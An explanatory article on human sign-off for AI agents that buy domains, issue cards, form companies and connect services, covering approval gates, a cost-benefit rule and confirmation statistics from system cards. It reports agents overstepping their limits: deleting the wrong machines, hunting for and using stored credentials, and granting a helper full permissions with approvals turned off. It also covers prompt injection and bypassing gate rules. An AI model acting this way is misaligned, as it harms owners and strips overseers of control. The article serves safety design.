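# Which AI agent actions should need human sign-off: cards, domains, companies and connected services

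## What does it mean for an agent to need sign-off?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a payment service or a browser. Agents can now spend money, register web addresses and open accounts for their users. Sign-off means that a person approves an action before it takes effect. Anyone who builds or uses an agent has to decide which actions need sign-off and what the person sees when asked to give it.

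Suppose an owner types "launch a small online shop" and leaves the rest to the agent. The agent may form a company to own the business, buy a domain (the shop's web address), get a payment card, and connect outside services such as hosting, a database and analytics.

By 2026 companies offered tools that let agents do most of this. The payments company Stripe previewed single-use virtual cards for agents in *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026), and launched a wallet that agents can pay from, subject to the owner's spending approvals. Its Projects tool can add a database or a hosting service with one typed command, and can open a new account with the provider. InfoQ (2026) described an agent opening an account with the internet company Cloudflare and buying a domain there. In April Stripe listed incorporation by typed command only as a plan for the third quarter, but its competitor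 Meow advertised an agent that forms a company and opens its bank account in roughly 15 minutes, in *Stripe Atlas Alternatives in 2026* (2026).

### Between the model's decision and its effect

A language model only produces text, so it can't buy anything by itself. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a domain-purchase tool and the address to buy. Other software carries out the request and returns the result. The model reads the result and either makes another call or finishes. A job like the shop takes many of these rounds.

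Every round therefore has a gap between the model's request and the resulting action, and a check can be placed at any of several points in that gap.

The nearest is the software that runs the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passes each call first through any small checking programs the user has installed and then through the user's rules. Even if a checking program returns "allow", the rules can still block the call or require the user's approval.

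The operating system can also enforce limits, further out than the agent's own software. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont distinguishes permission rules, which the agent's software applies before a tool runs, from a sandbox, whose limits the core of the operating system enforces whatever the command does.

The last place is the service that receives the agent's request. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes digital keys that carry only chosen permissions, so Stripe rejects any request outside them. Any person, agent or system with a full secret key can do anything in the account.

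An agent's owner can't always stop an action between the agent's request and its execution. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually sees those calls only after they have finished. A check has to be made by whoever executes the action, or before the request reaches them.

### Forms of control

Sign-off in the strict sense is one of several ways to fill that gap. These ways differ in when the person decides and what happens if the person does nothing.

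- Approval of each action. The software stops a single tool call and shows a person an approval request, a message that describes the pending action and asks them to allow or refuse it. As Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, Claude Code in its manual mode does this before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- Approval of a plan. The agent sets out its steps, the person approves the list once, and the agent works through it. For the shop, one page might give the type of company, the domain, the card's limit and the services.
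- A standing rule. The person decides in advance to allow, refuse or ask about every action of a given kind. In Claude Code a rule that refuses beats one that asks, and one that asks beats one that allows, however narrowly anyone has worded the permission.
- A spending limit. The owner caps the total and leaves the individual purchases to the agent. InfoQ reported a default cap of $100 a month per provider for Stripe's tool, and Stripe has since let owners set their own cap for each service.
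- An automated reviewer. A separate model checks the agent's actions and allows, blocks or escalates them, as in Claude Code's auto mode.
- Notice with time to cancel. The software announces the action and carries it out after a delay unless the person objects.
- Handing the step to the person. The agent prepares everything and the person performs the step. In the Cloudflare case the agent does nearly all the work, but a human accepts the terms of service.

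A notice with time to cancel looks much like an approval request on the screen, but it lets the agent go ahead if the owner doesn't respond. If the owner is on a plane, for example, the agent will buy the domain after an unanswered notice, but not after an unanswered approval request.

One difficulty with approving a plan is that the plan may change afterwards. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that new sub-goals turn up while an agent works and that it has to replan as circumstances change. If someone else has taken the domain on the approved list, the agent needs a substitute, which the original approval may not cover.

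One form of sign-off can also turn into another. A Claude Code approval request can offer a plain "yes" and a "yes" that tells the software not to ask again about similar commands. Someone who chooses the second may think they are approving a single command, but they are also creating a standing rule that approves similar ones. For shell commands, that rule also applies to later sessions in the same project.

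Most products mix several forms. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found approval of individual actions in 15, configurable limits on what the agent can reach in 16, and written policies in 14. They found no product that automatically checked actions against the user's intent, although Anthropic had described such a check for Claude Code in March.

### An enforced gate and an instruction to ask

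An owner could also write "ask me before you spend anything" in the request. That looks like approval of each action, but it has a different basis.

An enforced gate is a check in software outside the model that stops an action until someone approves it, whatever the model decides. An instruction is just more text for the model to read. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the program enforces permission rules, while written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Wang and colleagues call relying on a plain-language policy "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because the agent interprets the policy with the same abilities that an attacker may have compromised.

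That goes a little far, because instructions can express things that gates cannot. "Check with me if the name is close to a competitor's" is a sensible instruction, and no simple rule can test for it. Wang and colleagues themselves argue that many security decisions depend on meaning, which pattern-matching misses. But an instruction works only if the model recognizes when it applies. The model may not classify a free trial that becomes a paid plan after 30 days as spending.

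Gates also fail because they stop only the calls they match. Anthropic gives the example of a Claude Code rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which publish code to a shared server. Adding an option between "git" and "push" gets the command past the rule, and Anthropic warns that rules of this kind are not a security boundary around a program. Similarly, a gate on the shop's card-issuing tool does not stop an agent that can reach a browser with the owner's own card saved in it. Checks at the service's end, such as a restricted key, are more reliable here because every route to the service has to pass through them.

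### Why an agent takes a wrong action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous and illustrates them with incidents from an internal log.

The first problem is excess initiative, where the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but overreaches by going further than the user would have approved. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine's settings for other access tokens, the digital keys that let software use an account. Anthropic finds this behaviour hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving,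 with no hostile reasoning to spot.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far an action reaches. For example, it assumes a resource is a test copy when other people depend on it, or assumes a branch is its own when it isn't. One logged case could be either kind of error. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

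In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a page, file or message to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. An agent setting up a shop reads many pages written by strangers.

Last, the model might pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice and that it tests every model it releases for this behavior.

All four causes could lead to the same event in the shop, such as the purchase of an unwanted second domain. The agent might have bought it to protect the brand, because it misread which name the owner chose, because it followed instructions on a web page, or for some purpose of its own. A sign-off requirement on domain purchases stops the transaction in each case, and nobody needs to work out the motive first. Anthropic makes the same point about its own reviewer, which is meant to block the action whatever the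 cause.

How well an instruction to ask works depends much more on why the agent goes wrong. It may restrain an over-helpful agent that remembers it. It does little to prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that is sure it has the right domain sees no reason to ask. Injected text can override it, and a model with its own goal would have a reason to ignore it.

Anthropic's log comes from engineers working on code, so it doesn't show how often each cause would arise with cards or company filings.

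### Second approvals before agents

Organisations used much the same safeguard against over-eager, mistaken and dishonest people long before they had agents. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) included it in its 2014 standards for federal agencies as "segregation of duties", which means that no one person should do all three of the following: authorise a transaction, hold the assets and keep the accounts. The rule for US government purchase cards, *2-10. Separation of Duties*, forbids making one person responsible for an entire card transaction, to prevent both innocent errors and intentional fraud. Banks and payment firms call the two roles maker and checker. In Ripple's *Payment approvals*, the maker submits a payment and cannot approve it. PayPal's *What are Approvals and how do they work?* describes a similar arrangement for staff who share a business account.

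GAO also separates preventive controls, which stop a problem from occurring, from detective controls, which find it in time to correct it. Sign-off is preventive, while reviewing the agent's purchases every Friday is detective. The University of Colorado's finance policy (2008) ranked detective controls lower because they generally operate after the transaction is complete.

Stripe has built this old practice into a product that treats agents as one more kind of maker. Stripe (2026) listed the feature in April as a public preview called "Agent guardrails". According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an administrator chooses an action and can add conditions, such as an amount, a number of requests within a set period, or whether a team member or an agent made the request. The rule then either blocks the action or pauses it for a reviewer. Stripe recognises an agent by its key, which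 the business has tagged as an agent's.

| Action in the Stripe account | Whose actions a rule can cover | Default rule for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Add, update or delete a bank account | Staff and agents | No |
| Invite an administrator | Staff and agents | No |
| Create a payment intent (start collecting a payment) | Staff and agents | No |
| Create a refund | Staff and agents | Yes |
| Create a subscription | Staff and agents | No |
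| Cancel a subscription | Staff and agents | Yes |
| Create a credit note | Staff and agents | No |
| Create a customer balance transaction | Staff and agents | No |
| Create, update or delete an approval rule | Staff and agents | No |
| Convert currency | Agents only | Yes |
| Make an outbound payment | Agents only | Yes |
| Make an outbound transfer | Agents only | Yes |
| Create a payout | Agents only | Yes |

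When an agent attempts an action that a rule covers, Stripe returns an error and automatically files an approval request. The agent's program can attach a reason to the request. Stripe completes the action if the reviewer approves it and changes nothing if the reviewer refuses. A request that nobody has approved expires after 14 days. Stripe enforces the approval requirement itself, so it does not depend on the agent choosing to ask.

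Stripe can require approval for payouts, transfers and the other "agents only" actions, but only when the request carries an agent's key. The agent in Anthropic's log went looking for spare tokens. An agent that found the owner's ordinary secret key this way could create a payout without approval.

By default, sign-off is mostly required for actions that send money out. An agent can invite a new administrator or change a bank account without it, unless the business has added a rule or withheld that permission from the agent's key.

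Nobody can approve their own request, but Stripe counts the agent's key as a separate actor, so a sole owner can approve their own agent's requests. The shop's owner could therefore use the feature from the first day, but only for actions inside the Stripe account once the shop is running. The list doesn't include issuing a card, buying a domain, forming a company or connecting an outside service.

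## What makes an action serious enough to ask about?

Stripe's default rules for agents mostly cover actions that send money out of the account. An owner who wants a single setting for every service might choose a similar rule, such as "ask me about anything over $50". The agent would then ask before buying a $60 design for the shop's website, but it wouldn't ask before linking the owner's email account to an unfamiliar service, because that costs nothing.

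The free link could easily do more harm. In 2026 attackers used such a link to get into Vercel, a company that hosts websites. A Vercel employee had signed up for an office tool from Context.ai with a work account and, according to Context.ai's *Security Update*, granted "Allow All" permissions. An attacker then appears to have used a stolen access token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's Google account for work. The security company Trend Micro traced the intrusion to malware at Context.ai in about February. It reported that the intrusion exposed environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys, from some Vercel customers' projects. A person clicked "Allow" here, but an agent that connects services for a shop meets the same screens, and a price threshold doesn't reflect how much access they grant.

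### Tests for a single action

Price is a rough substitute for what the owner could lose. Several other tests come closer.

One factor is whether anyone can undo the action, and at what cost. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and defend software, calls this the most important criterion for automating an action, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each.

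| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes all changes to access and credentials | Ask each time |
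| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action meets the standard for R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. An undo button does not guarantee any of this. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased other people's work every time someone had edited the file in the meantime. An agent that restored yesterday's price list for the shop would erase the corrections the owner made this morning.

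Waghmare and Sufi also warn that an action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so the largest possible loss needs its own test. That loss is roughly the spending limit for a card, but it may exceed the whole balance for an unrestricted key to the shop's payment account.

Effects on other people count separately because the owner can accept a risk to the shop, but not on behalf of customers or suppliers. The owner may not hear about the damage. If the agent emails the wrong discount code to 500 customers, the owner can cancel the code, but the customers have already read the message and some have placed orders.

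Legal commitments have a similar problem. When the agent accepts terms of service, signs a lease or files company papers, someone else gains a claim on the owner, and that person or organization, or a government office, usually has a say in how the commitment ends. Most of these actions would fall into R3 even when they cost nothing.

Waghmare and Sufi classify disclosure of private data as R4, along with any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. Under their scheme, a business can lower the class of other actions by taking backups, but not the class of a disclosure, because a backup can't make a leaked customer list private again.

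An action is less likely to be wrong if the user asked for that exact step, but a wrong action does just as much damage either way. "Buy this domain for up to $15" leaves little room for error, while "launch a small online shop" doesn't mention a domain. Even when the request is exact, the agent can misread it or follow instructions planted on a web page.

### Lasting authority

A $50 purchase is normally over once the payment goes through, but some actions make further actions possible by creating a live card, an access token or a new administrator's account. The owner should judge these by everything they make possible, not only by what the agent plans to do. Suppose the agent links the owner's email to an analytics service so the service can send a weekly report. If the token also allows reading and deleting mail, the whole mailbox is at risk.

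The owner may also be unable to control how the access is used later. Once a service is linked, it can use its token from its own servers, where neither the agent's software nor the owner's rules can stop it. Anyone who steals the token can do the same, as happened to Vercel. The request to approve the link may therefore be the only one the owner sees.

The permission also lasts until someone revokes it. *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes attackers who trick people into clicking "Allow" on a genuine permission screen. A victim may think that changing the password solves the problem, but the attacker's token keeps working until the victim removes the app in the account's security settings.

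Some published scales already rank this kind of action high. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading data to delegating. It rates contacting a customer as "hard to reverse". Granting credentials to another agent falls in the last class, which the paper rates "amplifying" because it increases what agents can do next.

An agent doesn't need to ask about every token. A token that can only read the shop's visitor counts and expires in an hour exposes very little, and connecting hosting, a database and analytics may create a dozen like it. What a power covers, how long it lasts and who holds it matter more than whether it lasts at all. The owner can often restrict the power instead of answering more questions, for example by choosing a lower card limit or a narrower token.

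### A decision rule

All these tests give reasons to ask, but asking has a price too, so a rule needs both sides. Six quantities are enough for a simple version:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong
- q is the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong action
- L is the loss from a wrong action, after any reversal
- c is the cost of asking
- f is the chance that the reviewer refuses a right action
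- B is the value of a right action

If the agent acts without asking, a right action gains B and a wrong one loses L. The average result is

(1 − p)B − pL.

If the agent asks, the owner pays c every time. A right action goes ahead unless the reviewer refuses it, and a wrong action does damage only if the reviewer lets it through. The average result is

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − q)L − c.

Subtracting one from the other shows that asking is better when

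pqL > c + (1 − p)fB.

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. The right side is the burden of asking plus the value lost when the reviewer rejects a useful action. Most of the tests above help estimate L, and the exactness of the user's request helps estimate p.

The following figures are illustrative and based on the assumptions that 5% of the agent's actions are wrong, each question takes $1 worth of the owner's time and attention, and the reviewer never rejects a correct action. The last two columns show pqL for a reviewer who stops half of the wrong actions and for one who stops a tenth.

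| Action | Loss if wrong (L) | Loss prevented, q = 50% | Loss prevented, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $12 domain | $12 | $0.30 | $0.06 |
| Issue a card with a $200 limit | $200 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Form a company that costs $1,500 to unwind | $1,500 | $37.50 | $7.50 |

With the better reviewer, the agent should buy the domain without asking, but ask about the card and the company. With the worse reviewer, asking about the card only breaks even. The domain figure is based on the assumption that the purchase price is the whole loss. The card figure is based on the worst case, in which the full limit of a wrongly issued card is lost. The average loss is probably well below that.

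Asking is worthwhile when the potential loss exceeds c/(pq), which is $40 with the better reviewer and $200 with the worse one. An inattentive reviewer is therefore a reason to ask less often, because each question costs the same but prevents less loss. Experiments can measure q, and designers shouldn't assume it is high.

Wrongful refusals can also change whether the agent should ask. Suppose the card is worth $100 to the shop and the reviewer refuses 5% of correct actions. The right side of the rule rises from $1 to $5.75, which is more than the $5 loss that asking prevents, so the agent should issue the card without asking.

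Asking does not make an action safe either. Even with the better reviewer, half of the wrong company filings still go through, at an average cost of $37.50 per filing. Once the $1 cost of asking is included, the company has to be worth about $41 to the owner for asking and proceeding to be better than doing nothing. If it is worth less, the agent should skip the filing or the owner should find a better check.

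Horvitz applied this reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment and compared it with two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. The more harmful an unwanted action would be, the higher the probability LookOut needed before acting. Users could also set the thresholds directly, without working out how harmful a mistake would be. Most agent owners would likewise write "ask above $40" rather than calculate pqL for every tool call.

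Recent robotics papers use the same kind of comparison. Under the penalties in *CATWAY* (2026), a robot should carry out a command without asking only if the command is more than 18 times as likely to be clear as to be unsafe, so a 6% chance that it is unsafe is enough that the robot should not act without asking. The multiples for other problems are smaller.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that a person answers a robot's question correctly 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. A robot that correctly diagnoses its own fault 40% of the time then has an expected cost of 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The result depends heavily on the cost of the question. When a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask if its accuracy is below 82%. That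 cut-off falls to 24% at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

The $1 used for c above is therefore an important assumption, and no single figure suits every question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the costs of submitting a question, having a person answer it and delaying the task in the meantime. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) also considers how demanding and well justified each request is. For the shop, a glance at a card limit might cost less than a dollar, while checking a company filing might take twenty minutes. A question sent at midnight could hold up the launch until morning.

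### Where the rule breaks down

Small actions add up. The average loss on a $12 domain is only $0.30, so the rule never prompts a question, even if the agent buys thirty of them. The errors may also be correlated, because an agent that has misread the shop's name will get every domain wrong. Asking once about the whole $360 would prevent an average loss of $9, so the agent should have asked. The owner can fix this by applying the rule to the running total or setting a spending limit. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the idea beyond money with separate budgets for interruptions, questions and privacy costs.

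Averages also give little weight to rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $30,000 and closing the shop for good. With q at 50%, the average prevented loss is $0.75, so the agent would not ask. An owner who could not recover from that loss might reasonably want to be asked anyway. *Proactive Service Agents* handles such cases by separately capping the chance of a loss above some unacceptable level.

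The rule as derived counts only the owner's loss. In the Vercel case, some of the exposure fell on Vercel's customers, who had no part in the decision. An owner who saves a dollar by not asking and leaves the risk with customers will ask too rarely. L should include other people's losses in full, though the owner often has no way to estimate them.

The hardest number to estimate is usually p. LookOut could estimate it because Horvitz trained the program on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Someone launching one shop has no comparable record of company filings to learn from. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* points out that p depends on the accuracy of the acting agent, so figures from another agent may not help.

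The owner doesn't always need a precise value of p, though. Ignoring wrongful refusals, asking is worthwhile whenever p is above c divided by qL. With the illustrative figures and the better reviewer, that threshold is about 17% for the domain, 1% for the card and 0.13% for the company. Few owners could say whether their agent gets 2% or 8% of company filings wrong, but either figure is far above 0.13%, so the agent should ask. The decision is less clear for the card if the agent is very reliable, because p could be close to 1%.

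Prompt injection also makes the estimate less reliable, because an attacker chooses the action. An agent may be wrong in 1% of its ordinary payments but in nearly all of those that follow a planted instruction, and the attacker will try to pick a damaging one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes adversarial exposure among its five criteria, meaning whether an adversary can shape the information behind an action. The value of p should be higher for an agent that has just read strangers' web pages than for one working only from the owner's files.

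Finally, an action that is harmless by itself can complete a harmful series. Reading the customer list and fetching a web page are both ordinary work, but an agent that does both may be passing the list to an outsider through the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained planted instructions. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and checked which approval policies would have paused that action.

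| Policy | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about actions that change something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Also track what the agent has already read | 29 | 1,904 |

The last policy treats any action that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the owner has already approved the destination. It paused 11 more attack actions than the policy of asking about every change, with only nine more approval requests. All 11 pauses depended on treating a web request as a possible leak. The runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody answered the approval requests, so the figures measure only whether a person would have had a chance to stop the attack.

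### How published criteria compare

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give one of the most complete approval tests. Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft in which a person and an agent share a web browser. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the software asks the user. Scrolling never is, so it goes ahead. Clicking a button may be, so a separate language model decides whether the click needs approval, using four questions:

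- Could the action have real consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or take complex steps to undo?
- Does it affect the integrity of data, privacy or the state of an important system?
- Could it affect other users or outside parties in a significant way?

One "yes" is enough to require approval. Under its instructions, the model should require approval for actions such as submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase or typing sensitive information, but not for an ordinary web search. It should also do so when unsure.

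The four questions cover reversal, privacy and other people. They don't explicitly cover legal commitments or lasting authority, although the criterion of submitting a form would catch many of both. None concerns whether the user asked for the step, but the model receives the task history and could take that into account.

The larger difference from the decision rule is that the questions leave out probabilities and the drawbacks of asking. In effect they set c and f to zero, so any real chance of a preventable loss justifies a question. The $12 domain needs approval simply because it is a purchase. That is reasonable while someone is watching the browser, but less so when the owner has given the agent a job and gone to bed. Mozannar and colleagues studied a different kind of interruption, the agent's requests for clarification or help. They chose to disturb the user as little as possible,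 but report that they had no reliable data on when to interrupt.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses a simpler scheme, classifying actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning the damage if the action is wrong. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. OpenAI's risk policy for its browsing agent, Operator, uses much the same two criteria.

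The scheme is easy to apply when both scales agree. Drafting a product page is reversible and minor, while sending the customer list to a stranger is irreversible and serious. In other cases the scales conflict. A $12 domain may be hard to return but costs little. Taking the shop offline for an hour during a sale is easy to reverse, but the missed orders may never come back. To cover such cases, the decision rule combines the two scales into L, the loss that remains after any reversal.

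Actions that grant lasting authority are easy to underrate on the reversibility and impact scales. An access token does no damage when the agent creates it, and the owner can usually revoke it in a few clicks. But revoking a token doesn't undo anything that someone did with it while it worked, so the impact score has to cover everything the token permits until someone revokes it.

Huang and Zhou acknowledge that too coarse a classification blocks safe actions, while too fine a one is a burden to maintain. They also recommend nested limits, such as restricted network access and budget caps, as a second layer of protection, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together.

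Any of these schemes also depends on someone labelling the actions correctly. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed 148 with AI help. The review matched the draft for only 75 and gave a more serious class to 67 of the rest. The review was not independent, but it shows how much the class depends on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. They also compared their draft classes with toolmakers' safety hints for the 481 tools where they could. For 61 of these tools, whether the agent would ask for approval depended on which label it used. For 20 of those 61, an agent that relied on the toolmaker's hints would have gone ahead where the draft classes required approval.

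## Do agents stop and ask when they are supposed to?

The decision rule takes for granted that a question reaches the owner. An enforced gate ensures this for every action it matches. Where there is no gate, the owner depends on the model to notice that it should stop. The chance of stopping a wrong action, q, then has two parts:

q = r × h

Here r is the chance that the agent asks before a wrong action, and h is the chance that the owner refuses when asked. If the agent asks before 92% of wrong actions and the owner refuses half of those requests, q is 46%. If the agent never asks, q is zero, however careful the owner is.

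### How a model comes to ask

Since January 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published figures on whether several of its models stop and ask when they should, in safety reports called system cards. It trains its models to pause before actions that change something in the world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. It also gives the model a written confirmation policy that lists which kinds of action need approval. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), this policy is in the system message, text the model receives along with the user's request. Developers who build on the model can change the policy, and OpenAI can update its own rules quickly if it finds a problem.

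When the model reaches an action on the list, it is supposed to stop and ask the user, for example, whether to send the email it has drafted. If it doesn't ask, nothing outside the model stops the email from being sent. The model also has to judge whether the user's reply amounts to permission.

A gate moves those judgments out of the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes one that sits between the agent and its tools. Many agents reach their tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and a small program placed there can check each call before passing it on.

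Agents probably follow a confirmation policy more reliably when they are trained on it than when the owner types it into a request. Trained agents still sometimes fail to follow the policy, and developers can measure how often.

### Operator in January 2025

Operator was an early agent that used a web browser as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. For OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), testers first ran the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday jobs, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

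- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of wrongly removing labels from emails in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

A hundred prompts is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from real use, the true rate of the more serious errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

OpenAI then trained the model to ask before risky actions and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories. The model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which is roughly what one would expect from the 92% rate if users caught every mistake when asked. If users caught only half, confirmations would cut the risk by 46%.

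Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks instead of asking for approval, and it did so 94% of the time on an artificial test set. On sensitive sites such as email services, a feature called watch mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This enforced check is crude because it confirms that someone is present, but not that they approve of any particular step.

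### The scores since then

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported results for the most serious actions separately for the first time. In the test, the agent asked before every financial transaction and every change to permissions, such as who can open a shared document. Later cards give scores between 0 and 1, shown here as percentages.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmations |
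|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Not separate | Not separate | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The tests may have changed between cards, so small differences mean little. OpenAI also thought the 91% for ChatGPT agent was too low, because many of the apparent failures came from flaws in the test. Even so, the general score barely changed in a year and a half, while the models improved greatly at nearly everything else.

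A shop launch involves many steps, so even a low miss rate adds up. At a financial score of 98%, an agent that makes ten purchases has about an 18% chance of failing to ask at least once, if the misses are independent. At the general rate of 93%, the chance is 52%. The general rate may be the better guide for forming a company or connecting a service, since these aren't financial transactions as such. The permissions test from the ChatGPT agent card is the closest to a test of lasting authority, but the confirmation tables for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have no row for it.

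Over part of this period, agents became less likely to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. The two versions of Operator refused 92% and 98% of these tasks, while the later ChatGPT agent refused 89%.

Recall also doesn't penalize needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats such questions as a fault and includes a test for agents that ask permission as a way of avoiding work they could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a guide for developers, warns that this newer model is more likely to ask, and may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on.

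### High scores and more overreach

The GPT-5.6 card reports that the model asked nearly every time in the confirmation tests, yet it went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The second finding comes from a simulation in which OpenAI replayed real coding jobs from inside the company up to a certain point and let each model continue. An automated monitor graded each model's behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would likely not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than its predecessor, although the absolute rate stayed low. Monitoring of its actual use inside the company showed a similar increase. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence partly caused the increase.

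In one case, a user authorized a model to delete three remote machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it wiped machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It later acknowledged that this may have destroyed someone's unsaved work on machine 6. In another case, a user asked the model to keep a job running, and it found stored credentials and used them without the user's authorization.

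The confirmation tests use actions that OpenAI has already identified as needing approval. In the deletion case, the model apparently assumed it already had approval and applied it to different machines. OpenAI describes the general pattern as assuming that anything is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. An agent that reasons this way could ask before buying the shop's domain, then buy a substitute without asking if the first choice is taken.

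### What the agent ends up doing

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests outcomes more directly. Agents worked in realistic email, browsing, sales and project software on tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The testers ran each model with and without the confirmation policy and counted the bad outcomes.

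| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy cut unauthorized transactions by Sol, the older model, by about four fifths. It helped much less with Astra, which already avoided most of them. Astra without the policy also did better overall than Sol with it, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

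Sol's 7.4% rate on the workplace tasks is compatible with its 98% score for asking about financial transactions because the two tests are very different. OpenAI built the workplace tasks to be confusing, so the rates will overstate the risk in ordinary use. But owners most need an agent to ask in confusing situations, and Sol did noticeably worse in them than its 98% score would suggest.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra's advantage is only two- to threefold in these realistic settings, far less than in OpenAI's most striking test, where attacks on an off-limits target fell from 55.4% to zero. The table shows a two- to threefold gap with the policy in place, but a more than fivefold gap without it.

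In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags at level 3 or above, or about one in 1,600 tasks, against 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Without the user's agreement, Astra gave the helper every available permission on three connected services, turned off approval for its individual actions and set it running.

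The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a different weakness in simulated cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI reports that Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning indicated that no person had answered. Such an agent would count as a success in a test of recall because it asked, even though nobody had approved the action.

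These figures all concern OpenAI's models, and an owner shouldn't assume they apply to an agent built on Claude or Gemini. Google's models do the same sort of work, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists transactions on the user's behalf as an intended use.

### Two failures outside the test suite

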